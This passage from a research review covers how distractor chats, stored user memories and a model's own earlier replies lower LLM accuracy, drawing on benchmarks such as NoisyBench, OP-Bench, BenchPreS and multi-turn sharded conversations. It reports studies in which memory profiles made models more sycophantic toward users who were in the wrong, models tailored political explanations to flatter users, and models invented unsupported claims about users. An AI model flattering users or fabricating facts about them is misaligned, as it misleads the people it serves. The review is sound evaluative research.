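On the simulated shop, the small DeepSeek model scored 10.2 without a distractor and 0.8 with a plausible one. The harmonic mean of all 11 scores fell from 32.4 to 6.3, a loss of 80.6%, and the 0.8 makes up more than 70% of the sum of reciprocals in the denominator of the lower mean. The ordinary mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 44.7%. Without the shop, the harmonic mean fell by about 51%.

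The next table compares the losses that Lee and colleagues report with the losses in the ordinary mean, worked out from their scores.

| Model | Random chats, harmonic | Random chats, ordinary | Plausible distractors, harmonic | Plausible distractors, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 16.1% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.3% | 17.1% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 17.9% | 13.2% | 34.2% | 24.7% |
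| gpt-oss-120b | 23.8% | 19.0% | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.1% | 15.4% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.2% | 23.3% | 80.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.4% | 18.0% | 43.9% | 35.8% |

The harmonic mean is reasonable for someone who needs a model with no weak spots, but it is a poor guide to the average loss. By the ordinary mean, random chats lowered accuracy by 13% to 23%, which is still a lot for conversations unrelated to the question.

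The loss was also uneven across tasks. With random chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than 3 points on each retrieval dataset and 12.4 points on graduate-level science. Its score fell from 74.8 to 40.0 in the simulated shop and from 84.4 to 53.7 on the questions about being switched off, though the latter score measures which attitude the model expressed and has little to do with accuracy. On the six retrieval and reasoning datasets, the ordinary mean fell by 7% to 12% for the five larger models and by about 20% for the two smallest. These figures are probably NoisyBench's best evidence on whether unrelated chat makes models get questions wrong.

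These results may understate the effect on a user who asks once. For datasets that normally use accuracy, Lee and colleagues used *pass@k*, which counts a question as correct if at least one of k attempts is right. They set k to 8 unless the dataset had its own value. Suppose a distractor cuts a model's chance of answering correctly from 75% to 25%. With eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer falls only from almost 100% to 90%. The customer-service tasks, by contrast, count as solved only if all k attempts succeed. If k is more than 1, this exaggerates a loss of reliability, which may partly explain the steep drop in the shop.

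Lee and colleagues also mistakenly attribute two large drops in score to random distractors, though their table lists them under plausible distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 94.0% to 60.5% with plausible distractors, but only to 84.0% with random chats and 90.0% with random documents. DeepSeek-R1-0528's score fell from 93.0% to 33.7% with plausible distractors, but only to 85.0% with random chats.

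### What makes a distractor harmful

On NoisyBench, plausible distractors lowered accuracy more than random chats did for all seven models, although the two effects were almost equal for gpt-oss-120b. Singh and colleagues found a similar difference with only one or two extra turns. Across six models and four tasks, filler and repeated turns each lowered performance by about 2.5% to 3%, while generated turns close to the topic lowered it by about 7.9%. The loss from filler suggests that any interruption lowers performance somewhat, whatever it contains. The additional loss of about five points could come from the content of the generated turns or from their length, since they were much longer than filler such as "Hmm".

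*The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) has a cleaner comparison because it keeps the number of remarks in the dialogue constant. The experiment tested two models that take speech as input, MOSS and MiMo, and replaced two neutral remarks with two that each contained a different wrong answer. Accuracy on 3,000 questions fell by 5.5 percentage points for MOSS and 8.6 for MiMo, a loss that must come mostly from the content of the new remarks. In one example, a speaker mentions an orange backpack and a purple suitcase. MOSS correctly answers that the backpack is orange, but then gives orange as the colour of the suitcase too.

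In the marathon dialogue, a model could make the same kind of error by using the 18 from the energy gels as the number of jars in a box.

Distractors that resemble the target problem do little harm if the question makes clear which information to use. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) varied how similar a fixed number of distractors were to the target problem. Similar distractors lowered accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogy puzzles, where each one suggested a rival rule. They didn't lower it in a task where the question named the people or things to follow. So similar earlier conversation should be less likely to mislead a model when the user asks "How many jars are in my 7 boxes of 12?" than when the user asks "How many is that?"

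### Does longer reasoning help?

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning can make a model worse at ignoring irrelevant information. In their simplest test, they tell a model that it has, say, an apple and an orange, include up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits it has. The correct answer is always 2.

They varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In one experiment they set a budget for how much the model should reason. In the other they set no budget, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning in both experiments. With no budget and five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's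 o3 was more stable.

The result for DeepSeek R1 is hard to interpret because longer reasoning may cause errors or may be a sign that the model is already confused. Setting a reasoning budget is a better test of cause and effect. In that experiment, DeepSeek R1's decline disappeared but Claude Opus 4's remained, so the extra reasoning probably did cause some of Claude Opus 4's errors. The written reasoning suggests how this happens. Models would get caught up in the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

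The kind of distractor also mattered. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget and used snippets of computer code as distractors instead of probabilities, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with long reasoning, but o3's improved.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar pattern in NoisyBench. They grouped distractors by similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer. They conclude that more reasoning often worsens performance when distractors are present. But similar distractors could cause both the errors and the extra reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than results from experiments that set the reasoning budget.

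Comparisons between models with and without reasoning also give mixed results. In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of models that use tools, reasoning models were less robust than other models in most scenarios, though not in food delivery. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) hid text that looked like instructions in reference material. Reasoning made distraction worse in dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, but helped in large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. A tester therefore has to try each model at several lengths of reasoning, since one model's results are a poor guide to another's.

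### Can models tell that the topic has changed?

A model could avoid many of these errors by noticing that the user has changed the subject. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes. The researchers joined the openings of different conversations, so they knew where each change occurred. At every user turn, they asked ten models whether the user was changing or continuing the subject and which earlier turns were relevant.

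At a change of topic, the correct list of relevant turns is empty. Sinha and colleagues define the *over-carry rate* as

over-carry rate = topic changes at which the model lists any earlier turn / all topic changes

so 0 is the best score. A model that never listed any turns would get a perfect 0, which is why they also report F1 for recognising topic changes and for recognising continuations.

On factual questions and answers, o3 detected topic changes with an F1 of 0.97 and listed old turns as relevant at 0.3% of the changes (its over-carry rate). Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.62 and listed old turns as relevant at 88% of the changes. On small talk, GPT-4o mini had the highest F1 of the ten models, 0.81, but listed at least one old turn as relevant at every change, so a model can recognise that the topic has changed and still treat the old material as useful.

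However, small talk may be an unfair test. If somebody mentions a dog and later asks about weekend plans, the dog could well be relevant. The correct list is empty only because the two parts came from different conversations, which the models could not have known. This could explain why even o3 had an over-carry rate of 31% on small talk.

Adding a linking phrase before the new topic helped. It lowered o3's rate on small talk to 18% and raised every model's F1 for topic changes at least slightly. Most models were worse at detecting changes later in the conversation. This included reasoning models, although their scores fell more gradually.

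Sinha and colleagues didn't measure whether models that listed old turns also gave worse answers. Myung's experiment comes closer because the model has to act on each request by choosing one of six tools, such as a calculator or a weather service. The request comes either alone or in the middle of a conversation that mixes several topics. In 900 paired comparisons across nine models, accuracy fell from 99.9% on single requests to 76.3% in mixed conversations. A typical mistake was to choose the stock-price tool for a weather question because the previous question was about shares.

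The size of the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o fell only from 100% to 99%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 100% to 47%. Accuracy was 98% in conversations involving two tools and 64% in those involving five, but showed no clear trend with the number of turns. This suggests that competing topics lowered accuracy more than length did.

The largest accuracy drop in Myung's tests was on a different task, in which the user asks at the start for answers of at most five sentences. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 39.6% when unrelated topics followed that request. But here the models gave the history too little weight, because they lost track of an instruction that still applied. A score that combined the two tasks would hide this difference.

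### Training models to ignore distractors

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three of the smaller models. Prompts designed to help models find relevant material lowered the average score with random chats slightly for two models and by 27.4% for the third. Training the models to imitate good answers lowered it by 24% to 38%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, worked better. Lee and colleagues first rewarded correct final answers, but a model can reach those by luck or from memory, even if its reasoning relied on the distractor. They therefore added a *rationale-aware reward*. The training questions came with useful hints mixed among the distractors, and the model got the extra reward if it copied or paraphrased the useful part while reasoning. A model judge compared the part the model had picked out with the correct passage.

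With random chats, the combined reward raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 34.8 to 40.8, of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 23.0 to 26.5, and of Qwen3-30B from 49.4 to 50.5. Rewarding correct answers alone gave scores of 39.2, 21.6 and 50.3, respectively. The extra reward added between 0.2 and 4.9 points, with the smallest gain for the largest model.

It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from resisting distraction. Lee and colleagues write that the training also improved performance without distractors, so the models may simply have become better at answering questions. The untrained Qwen3-4B's scores are also inconsistent between two tables. In the main NoisyBench results, the untrained model averages 46.5 with random chats, higher than the trained model's 40.8. On competition mathematics, it scores 60.0 in one table and 16.5 in the other, although Lee and colleagues list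 the same version of the model for both.

### Newer models

More recent tests suggest that the strongest models are now less affected by irrelevant material, at least in logic problems. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on 576 tasks with no distractors and then with up to 20. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than most other models, and Qwen3-32B lost the most. Adding distractors changed some answers from wrong to right, but it changed more from right to wrong.

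*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), from November, tested open models on four-step deductions with a growing number of irrelevant rules. Most models' accuracy was stable with 32 irrelevant rules. Two small models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B, still answered every problem correctly with 128, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. Neither size nor reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

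Both tests put the irrelevant rules in the same prompt as the problem, so they are only indirect evidence about conversation history. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also older than GPT 6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The newer models score high on MultiChallenge, but that test measures how well models use earlier turns, so the scores don't show whether unrelated turns lower accuracy.

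## Do remembered facts about a user enter answers where they do not belong?

In the tests so far, the irrelevant material was in the same conversation or prompt as the question. Stored user memory can also bring in irrelevant material from conversations that ended months ago. Models often add remembered facts to answers where they don't belong, but the rates vary widely, partly because of the instructions that accompany the memory.

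### How a remembered fact reaches the model

A memory system first turns conversations into notes. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each user's conversations in chunks of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). After each chunk, the model updated a profile of at most 20 sentences. Other systems keep a long list of separate notes, such as "The user has kids."

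When a new message arrives, a system with a long list has to choose which notes to include. It typically converts the message and each note into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and ranks the notes by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

where q is the vector for the message and m is the vector for a note. Higher values mean that the two are closer in meaning. The system then takes a fixed number of notes from the top of the ranking. Every ranking has a top, so a system that takes five notes will return five even if none of them is relevant. If the marathon runner had only a few stored notes, the one about the race would come back with the question about jars. Setting a minimum similarity would prevent some of this, but it would also exclude some useful notes.

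A note can also mislead the model even when it is similar to the message. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user asks for audio to help with falling asleep, and the system retrieves a note that the user likes music with a strong rhythm. The model may then recommend fast tracks.

Finally, the software adds the chosen notes to the model's input as text, usually with an instruction about how to use them. Some systems skip the ranking and include every note. Either way, the model has to work out which notes are relevant.

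### OP-Bench

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep remembered facts out of answers where they don't belong. It has 1,700 items about 20 users, whose histories come from LoCoMo, an existing dataset of long conversations. Of the items, 318 are questions unrelated to the user's interests, and 100 are baiting questions, which only seem related. Another 882 test whether a model keeps giving similar replies to different questions. The other 400 test sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user, including by claiming to remember things the user never said.

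In one fully irrelevant item, a user called Evan asks what role young voters play in elections. The memory system returns five notes, which mention his children, the island where he grew up and his attempts to eat better in small steps. GPT-4o-mini gives a sensible answer, but adds that Evan's children may be starting to follow politics and compares each vote to one of his "small healthy swaps". The reply scores 0.5 out of 1.

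In a baiting item, James asks for something to do during a boring meeting. The notes about him mention programming and a gaming marathon with friends. The model suggests taking notes or doodling, then planning his next gaming marathon. This response scores 0.4.

The model judge that gives these scores is also GPT-4o-mini. It receives only the question and the reply, so it can't distinguish a remembered fact from an invented one. On a sample of 200 replies, its irrelevance scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, which is good enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

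The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average scores, multiplied by 100, with four memory systems. RAG only retrieves passages from a user's history, while the other three also summarise or organise it. The last column shows accuracy on LoCoMo's own questions, which require the model to remember the conversations.

| Memory system | Fully irrelevant | Baiting | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | – |
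| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 6.1 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 56.8 |

The score without memory, 99.9, is close to 100 by construction, because a model with no notes about Evan can't bring up his children unless it invents them. Hu and colleagues also selected the items partly for the gap between replies with and without memory. Reviewers compared the two replies to each question and kept the question only if memory had made the reply inappropriate. They kept 1,700 of 4,289 candidates. This selection makes a drop almost inevitable, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how often memory makes answers worse in everyday use.

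The instructions also encouraged personal remarks by telling the model to act as the user's friend and, when relevant, to use the user's memory and personality to make the reply engaging. In one printed input, for a question about budgeting, the notes end by telling the model not to violate any of the user's preferences and to explain how the reply avoids conflicts. The model can hardly give that explanation without mentioning the preferences.

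The differences between memory systems are more informative because all the systems were tested on the same questions. MEMOS was the best at supplying facts when a question required them, but it was also among the most intrusive, bringing facts into answers where they didn't belong. Mem0 was intrusive too, and it wasn't much use for supplying facts that were required.

Hu and colleagues report that the overall score drops by 26.2% to 61.1% across six models. The 61.1% figure is inconsistent with their table. It comes from Qwen3-235B with MEMOS, whose printed average is 31.58, but its three category scores average 37.1. With 37.1, the drop is about 54%.

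Some of the scores are also debatable. For example, Audrey, whose notes often mention dogs, asks for a fun way to spend a free afternoon. A reply that suggested taking her dogs to the park scored 0.2, though she might well have liked the idea.

To find out why models use irrelevant notes, Hu and colleagues examined *attention weights*, which control how much the model draws on each piece of the input as it computes the next word. In Qwen3-8B, the notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's message, even after an adjustment for length. This shows that the model was not skipping over the notes, but not that they changed the reply, because the effect of a piece of text also depends on the information it carries and how later calculations use it. Removing individual notes and comparing the replies would be a better test of whether they changed it.

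They also report that attention returned to the user's message when the model filtered the notes before answering. But in the example they show, the filter had removed every note, so the model had no notes left to attend to.

### BenchPreS

A model that ignored all its notes would do well on the irrelevance questions in OP-Bench. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model uses some preferences and leaves out others in the same reply. Its ten invented users each have about 152 stored facts, including five writing preferences, such as a humorous tone, bold text, emojis or a nickname. The model receives all of a user's facts and writes 39 formal messages for that user, to recipients such as a tax agent, a landlord or a court clerk. For example, bold text may suit a message to a tax agent, but a humorous tone does not.

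Three annotators judged whether each preference suited each message, and the dataset includes only cases on which they all agreed. The two main scores are

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

An ideal model would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. All ten models could list the users' preferences perfectly when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain their errors. One model greeted a bank loan officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and another signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo".

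Yoon and colleagues conclude that the rate at which models misapply preferences rises and falls with the rate at which they apply suitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest of both rates, at 86.5% and 88.7%, and Mistral 7B had the lowest, at 38.5% and 49.8%. This pattern would suggest that models differ in how readily they apply any preference, suitable or not. A model that selected preferences by context could reduce the first rate without reducing the second. On this view, Mistral 7B misapplied fewer preferences only because it applied fewer of any kind.

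Comparing the ten models gives weak evidence that applying suitable preferences more often goes with misapplying unsuitable ones more often. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.49, but only 0.07 without Mistral 7B. GPT-5.2 applied suitable preferences almost as often as Gemini 3 Pro but misapplied less than half as many unsuitable ones. Comparing the same model under different settings gives better evidence. When Yoon and colleagues turned on reasoning in two models, both rates rose.

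They also added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and suppress the rest. The next table shows both rates before and after this change.

| Model | Misapplied, before | Misapplied, after | Appropriate, before | Appropriate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
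| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Misapplication fell by 19 to 74 percentage points, while appropriate use fell by only 1 to 4. Using all preferences less often couldn't explain this difference. The models can evidently tell many suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, but they don't reliably do so unless prompted to. The original prompt, which follows a template that OpenAI used in September 2025, only tells the model to consider the memories when responding. The added sentences strongly hint at what the test measures, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

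All 39 messages in BenchPreS are formal, so a model that never joked would correctly suppress every preference for humour without considering the recipient. PairPref is stricter in this respect because it tests the same preference in two situations.

Misapplied preferences can also make the message less effective. A model judge rated how well each message achieved its purpose, from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 4.86 without stored preferences to 3.75 with them, while GPT-5.2's barely changed.

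### Does memory make models more agreeable?

Both benchmarks use invented questions or users. Jain and colleagues collected real histories from 38 American college students, who used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent it 90 messages on average. They then asked five models ten questions about personal conflicts, varying the material in the history. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

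The table shows how often this happened with no history and how many percentage points the rate changed with each of three kinds of material. The synthetic conversations came from a public dataset, contained nothing about the user, and were as long as the real histories, so they acted much like placebo turns.

| Model | No history | Synthetic conversations | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
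| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 30% to about 75%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the real histories or the profiles, and it became less agreeable after the synthetic conversations. The last two columns are estimates for participants who were neither men nor liberal, but the differences between participant groups weren't significant.

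For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1 Mini, real histories had about the same effect as synthetic ones, so most of that increase probably has nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout's results are harder to interpret because it produced gibberish with many long histories, and Jain and colleagues had to exclude 55% of its synthetic histories and 38% of its real ones.

The large increases with memory profiles may have been caused in large part by the prompt that came with them, as Jain and colleagues suggest. It told the model to respond on the basis of the user's personality, while the real histories came with no such instruction. Giving the model the same prompt with another person's profile would help to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the profile.

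They also tested whether models echo users' political views, which, unlike simply agreeing with a user, requires knowing or guessing those views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten topics, with and without the participant's history, and participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference, but the match improved when the model could infer the participant's politics. Very accurate guesses were associated with ratings about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than when the model declined to guess.

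### Guessing facts about the user

Some of those guesses rested on very little evidence. In one example from the survey, a reply infers "a practical, centrist mindset" from a user's interest in accurate data and health. Another reply, about a conversation on statistics and programming, says there is no basis for a guess. That is the better answer, because the conversation doesn't give enough evidence to determine the user's politics.

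In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models make such leaps. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, typically a job and one or two hobbies, and set six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's flat. Claude Opus 4.7 then classified each of the 143,616 claims the models made about the users. A claim counted as unsupported if it relied on a stereotype or had no basis in the three facts.

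Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported, but the tasks encouraged much of this. A model can't describe a stranger's flat without making things up, and the judge counted these inventions as errors even when the task required them. The rate was 59% for the flat task and 27% for the gift task. The gift task is closer to an ordinary request, so 27% is probably the better guide to everyday use.

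The models also estimated poorly how much they had invented. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 48.7% of them as unsupported. Within each model, though, the self-assessments identified which claims were unsupported somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.83.

An unsupported claim can do more damage if a memory system saves it, because the model may later receive its own guess as a fact about the user. In a small trial over eight rounds of conversation, nine of the 12 models added inferred attributes at a steady rate, roughly 5 to 15 per round, and the fastest rarely removed any. But the trial used only two invented people, and the prompt told the models to preserve earlier attributes, so it shows that guesses can build up but doesn't measure how often they do in real products.

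Guesses about a user's mood or state of mind have a further problem, which is that a model may give a different answer each time. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested this on 15 Polish call-centre calls, divided into 552 segments averaging less than six seconds. Three models received the audio and transcripts and rated each segment four times on measures of emotion, engagement, thinking style and so on. The researchers calculated the *intraclass correlation* for each measure:

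ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

where B is the variation between segments, W is the variation between repeated ratings of the same segment, and k is the number of ratings. If the model gives a segment the same rating every time, W is 0 and the ICC is 1. If B is 5, W is 1 and k is 4, the ICC is 4/8 = 0.5. The average of the four ratings is more reliable, with an ICC of (B − W)/B = 0.8, but a chatbot that reacts to a user's mood after each message normally has only one rating to go on.

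Only 31 of 213 measures met the researchers' criteria. The criteria seem to require stability across all three models, since each model alone had more measures with an ICC of at least 0.9 (about 50 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 90 for GPT-4o audio and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Measures of emotion were among the least stable, with an average single-rating ICC of 0.50 and 0.45 for the two Gemini models and 0.78 for GPT-4o audio. The models may do better with longer written conversations, which give them more evidence.

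Even perfectly repeatable ratings can be wrong. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' inferences about people's personalities with those people's answers to a short questionnaire. The best model's inferences correlated with the answers at 0.05 for being reserved, 0.15 for being trusting and 0.17 for tending to find fault with others. With correlations this close to 0, a memory system that saved such inferences would store little accurate information about the user.

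### What the remedies cost

The two extra sentences in BenchPreS reduced useful personalisation only slightly, but filtering notes before the model answers can reduce it more. Hu and colleagues' most effective filter shows a model several worked examples, then has it reason about which notes are relevant and delete the others. With GPT-4o-mini and MemU, this raised the score on fully irrelevant questions from 38.0 to 79.5, while accuracy on LoCoMo fell only from 56.8 to 53.6. With MEMOS, the filter raised that score to 79.8, but LoCoMo accuracy fell from 77.9 to 69.4. It also added about three seconds to each reply.

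The filter helped much less with baiting questions, where MemU's score rose only from 37.4 to 49.8, probably because the filter has to judge relevance from the same misleading resemblance that causes the model's errors. The filter lowered both irrelevance scores for plain RAG, which had been the least intrusive system without it.

In another method, the model drafts an answer, criticises its use of the notes and rewrites the answer. With MEMOS, this raised LoCoMo accuracy to 84.1 but left the score on fully irrelevant questions at 46.6.

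*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept all the notes about a user but grouped them by area of life instead of listing them together. Across seven models, the best version of this method reduced the use of notes from one area in answers to questions about another by 8.8% on average, without making the memory less useful. The gain is modest, but the method requires no extra training.

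These remedies all rely on someone other than the user to decide when a personal detail is welcome. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) instead asks users to compare replies that use their memories in different ways. It then trains a reward model, which scores replies, to predict whether and how a memory should shape the answer. This could settle cases such as Audrey's dogs, where the user is the best judge. It is riskier for personal advice, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and a model trained on their choices could learn to use memory to flatter them.

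## Do models lean too heavily on their own earlier replies?

A model's guess can become part of its later input even without a memory system. Suppose the model in the colleague dialogue answers too soon with "They dismissed her", and the user then asks what to write to Dana. The guess is now part of the history, so the model may draft a note of sympathy for someone who left by choice.

The guess adds no evidence. The model based it on the empty desk, the meeting and the missing card. Given those clues, it was equally likely to make the guess whichever way Dana left, so

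likelihood ratio = P(guess | clues, dismissal) / P(guess | clues, resignation) = 1

and the odds stay where the clues put them. A model that grows surer of a dismissal because it has already said so is counting the same clues twice.

Earlier replies can still be useful, for example when they contain a draft that the user wants to change or a calculation that the model would otherwise have to repeat.

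### Changing one word

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changed a single word of the history. The experiment put pairs of yes-or-no questions to 22 open models, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the history as the model's own, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured

κ = log-odds of a second "Yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of a second "Yes" after "No"

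where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)). If the chance of a second "Yes" were 60% after a first "Yes" and 40% after a first "No", κ would be 0.81. The two inputs differ in one token, so nothing else can explain the shift. Armstrong also found a pattern of activity inside each model that carried most of the effect. Cancelling it left at most 17%.

It's harder to say whether the shift is a mistake. In the main version, the model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking an opinion survey. Someone who calls chess a sport is presumably more likely to call it physically demanding, so that person's first answer is evidence about their second.

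*AMEL* (2026) found something closer to a clear error. It tested 12 models that judged many separate items in one conversation, where the verdict on one item should not affect the next. In 10 of the 12, a history of mostly one verdict shifted later verdicts toward it. The average effect was small, about 0.17 standard deviations, and five one-sided turns had as much effect as fifty. Testers who use a model as a judge can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each item.

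### Tasks revealed in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that models do worse when they reply before they have all the information. It compared giving models complete instructions at the start with "sharded" conversations, which reveal the instructions piece by piece over several turns. The paper won a best paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) provides code for repeating the experiments.

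In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains a net 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long Jay will take and then supplies the facts one at a time, with the melting last. A model that answers before the last message will probably give 3 hours.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task, under three main conditions. In the full condition, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In the sharded condition, it gets at most one piece of the instruction per turn from a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini. In the concatenated condition, it gets all the pieces at once as a list.

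The table gives average scores out of 100, worked out from the paper's results for each model.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Calls to other software | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Arithmetic | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Captions for tables | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

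Laban and colleagues divided each model's sharded score on each task by its full score and averaged the ratios, which gives an average loss of 39%. The average score fell from about 66 to about 40. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a loss of only 28% and doesn't match the paper's table.

Cutting up an instruction also rewords it. If the rewording had lost information, models would do worse even in the concatenated condition, where they see all the pieces together. There, they kept 95.1% of their full-condition score, so rewording explains little of the loss. The figure is high partly because Laban and colleagues discarded instructions that scored below 80% of the full condition in trial runs with the pieces joined together. This is sensible for a control, but it means the 95.1% doesn't show that rewording is harmless in general.

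This control doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own replies, because a sharded conversation also spreads the user's information over several messages, and a model may neglect some of them. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns.

### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each condition and split the drop in performance into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th-percentile score, roughly how well a model does on a good run. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good runs and bad ones. From the full to the sharded condition, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

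The models could therefore often still do a task on a good run. But when answers are scored only as right or wrong, separating aptitude from unreliability exaggerates the contrast between them. A model that solves an instruction in six runs out of ten scores 100 for both. If its success rate fell from ten in ten to six in ten on every instruction, the whole loss would count as unreliability rather than lost aptitude.

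Random word choice explains only some of the variation. With that randomness set to zero, unreliability in sharded conversations was still about 30 points. Laban and colleagues attribute this to small early differences that grow as the conversation goes on.

### The part played by premature answers

Laban and colleagues think that models answer prematurely and then rely on those answers. In their code and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth.

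These figures probably overstate the harm. Nobody assigned the models to answer early or late, and some instructions may be harder to get right and also lead models to answer early. The simulation also stops as soon as the model gives a correct answer. If the researchers measured timing against the turns that actually took place, a successful first attempt would always fall in the last fifth.

The recap experiment is more convincing. At the end of an unsuccessful conversation, the user said that the earlier answers were wrong and restated every piece in one list. The model then had all the information from the concatenated condition, plus its own failed attempts. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 without the recap, 76.6 with it, and 90.9 in the concatenated condition. Missing information can't easily explain the 14-point gap between the recap and concatenated conditions. That gap is also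 a conservative figure, because sharded conversations are scored on their best attempt, while the concatenated condition allows only one.

Among programs that worked, those from sharded conversations were 27% longer than those from full instructions, which also suggests that models patch their earlier attempts instead of starting again.

A simple warning helped only slightly. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask questions, its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2.

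It is unclear whether losses would be as large with real users. A real person might correct a wrong guess, which the simulated user rarely did. But Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because real users are less orderly and may never supply all the information. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting complex instructions into just two pieces also caused a large drop, so the loss doesn't depend on giving out facts one by one.

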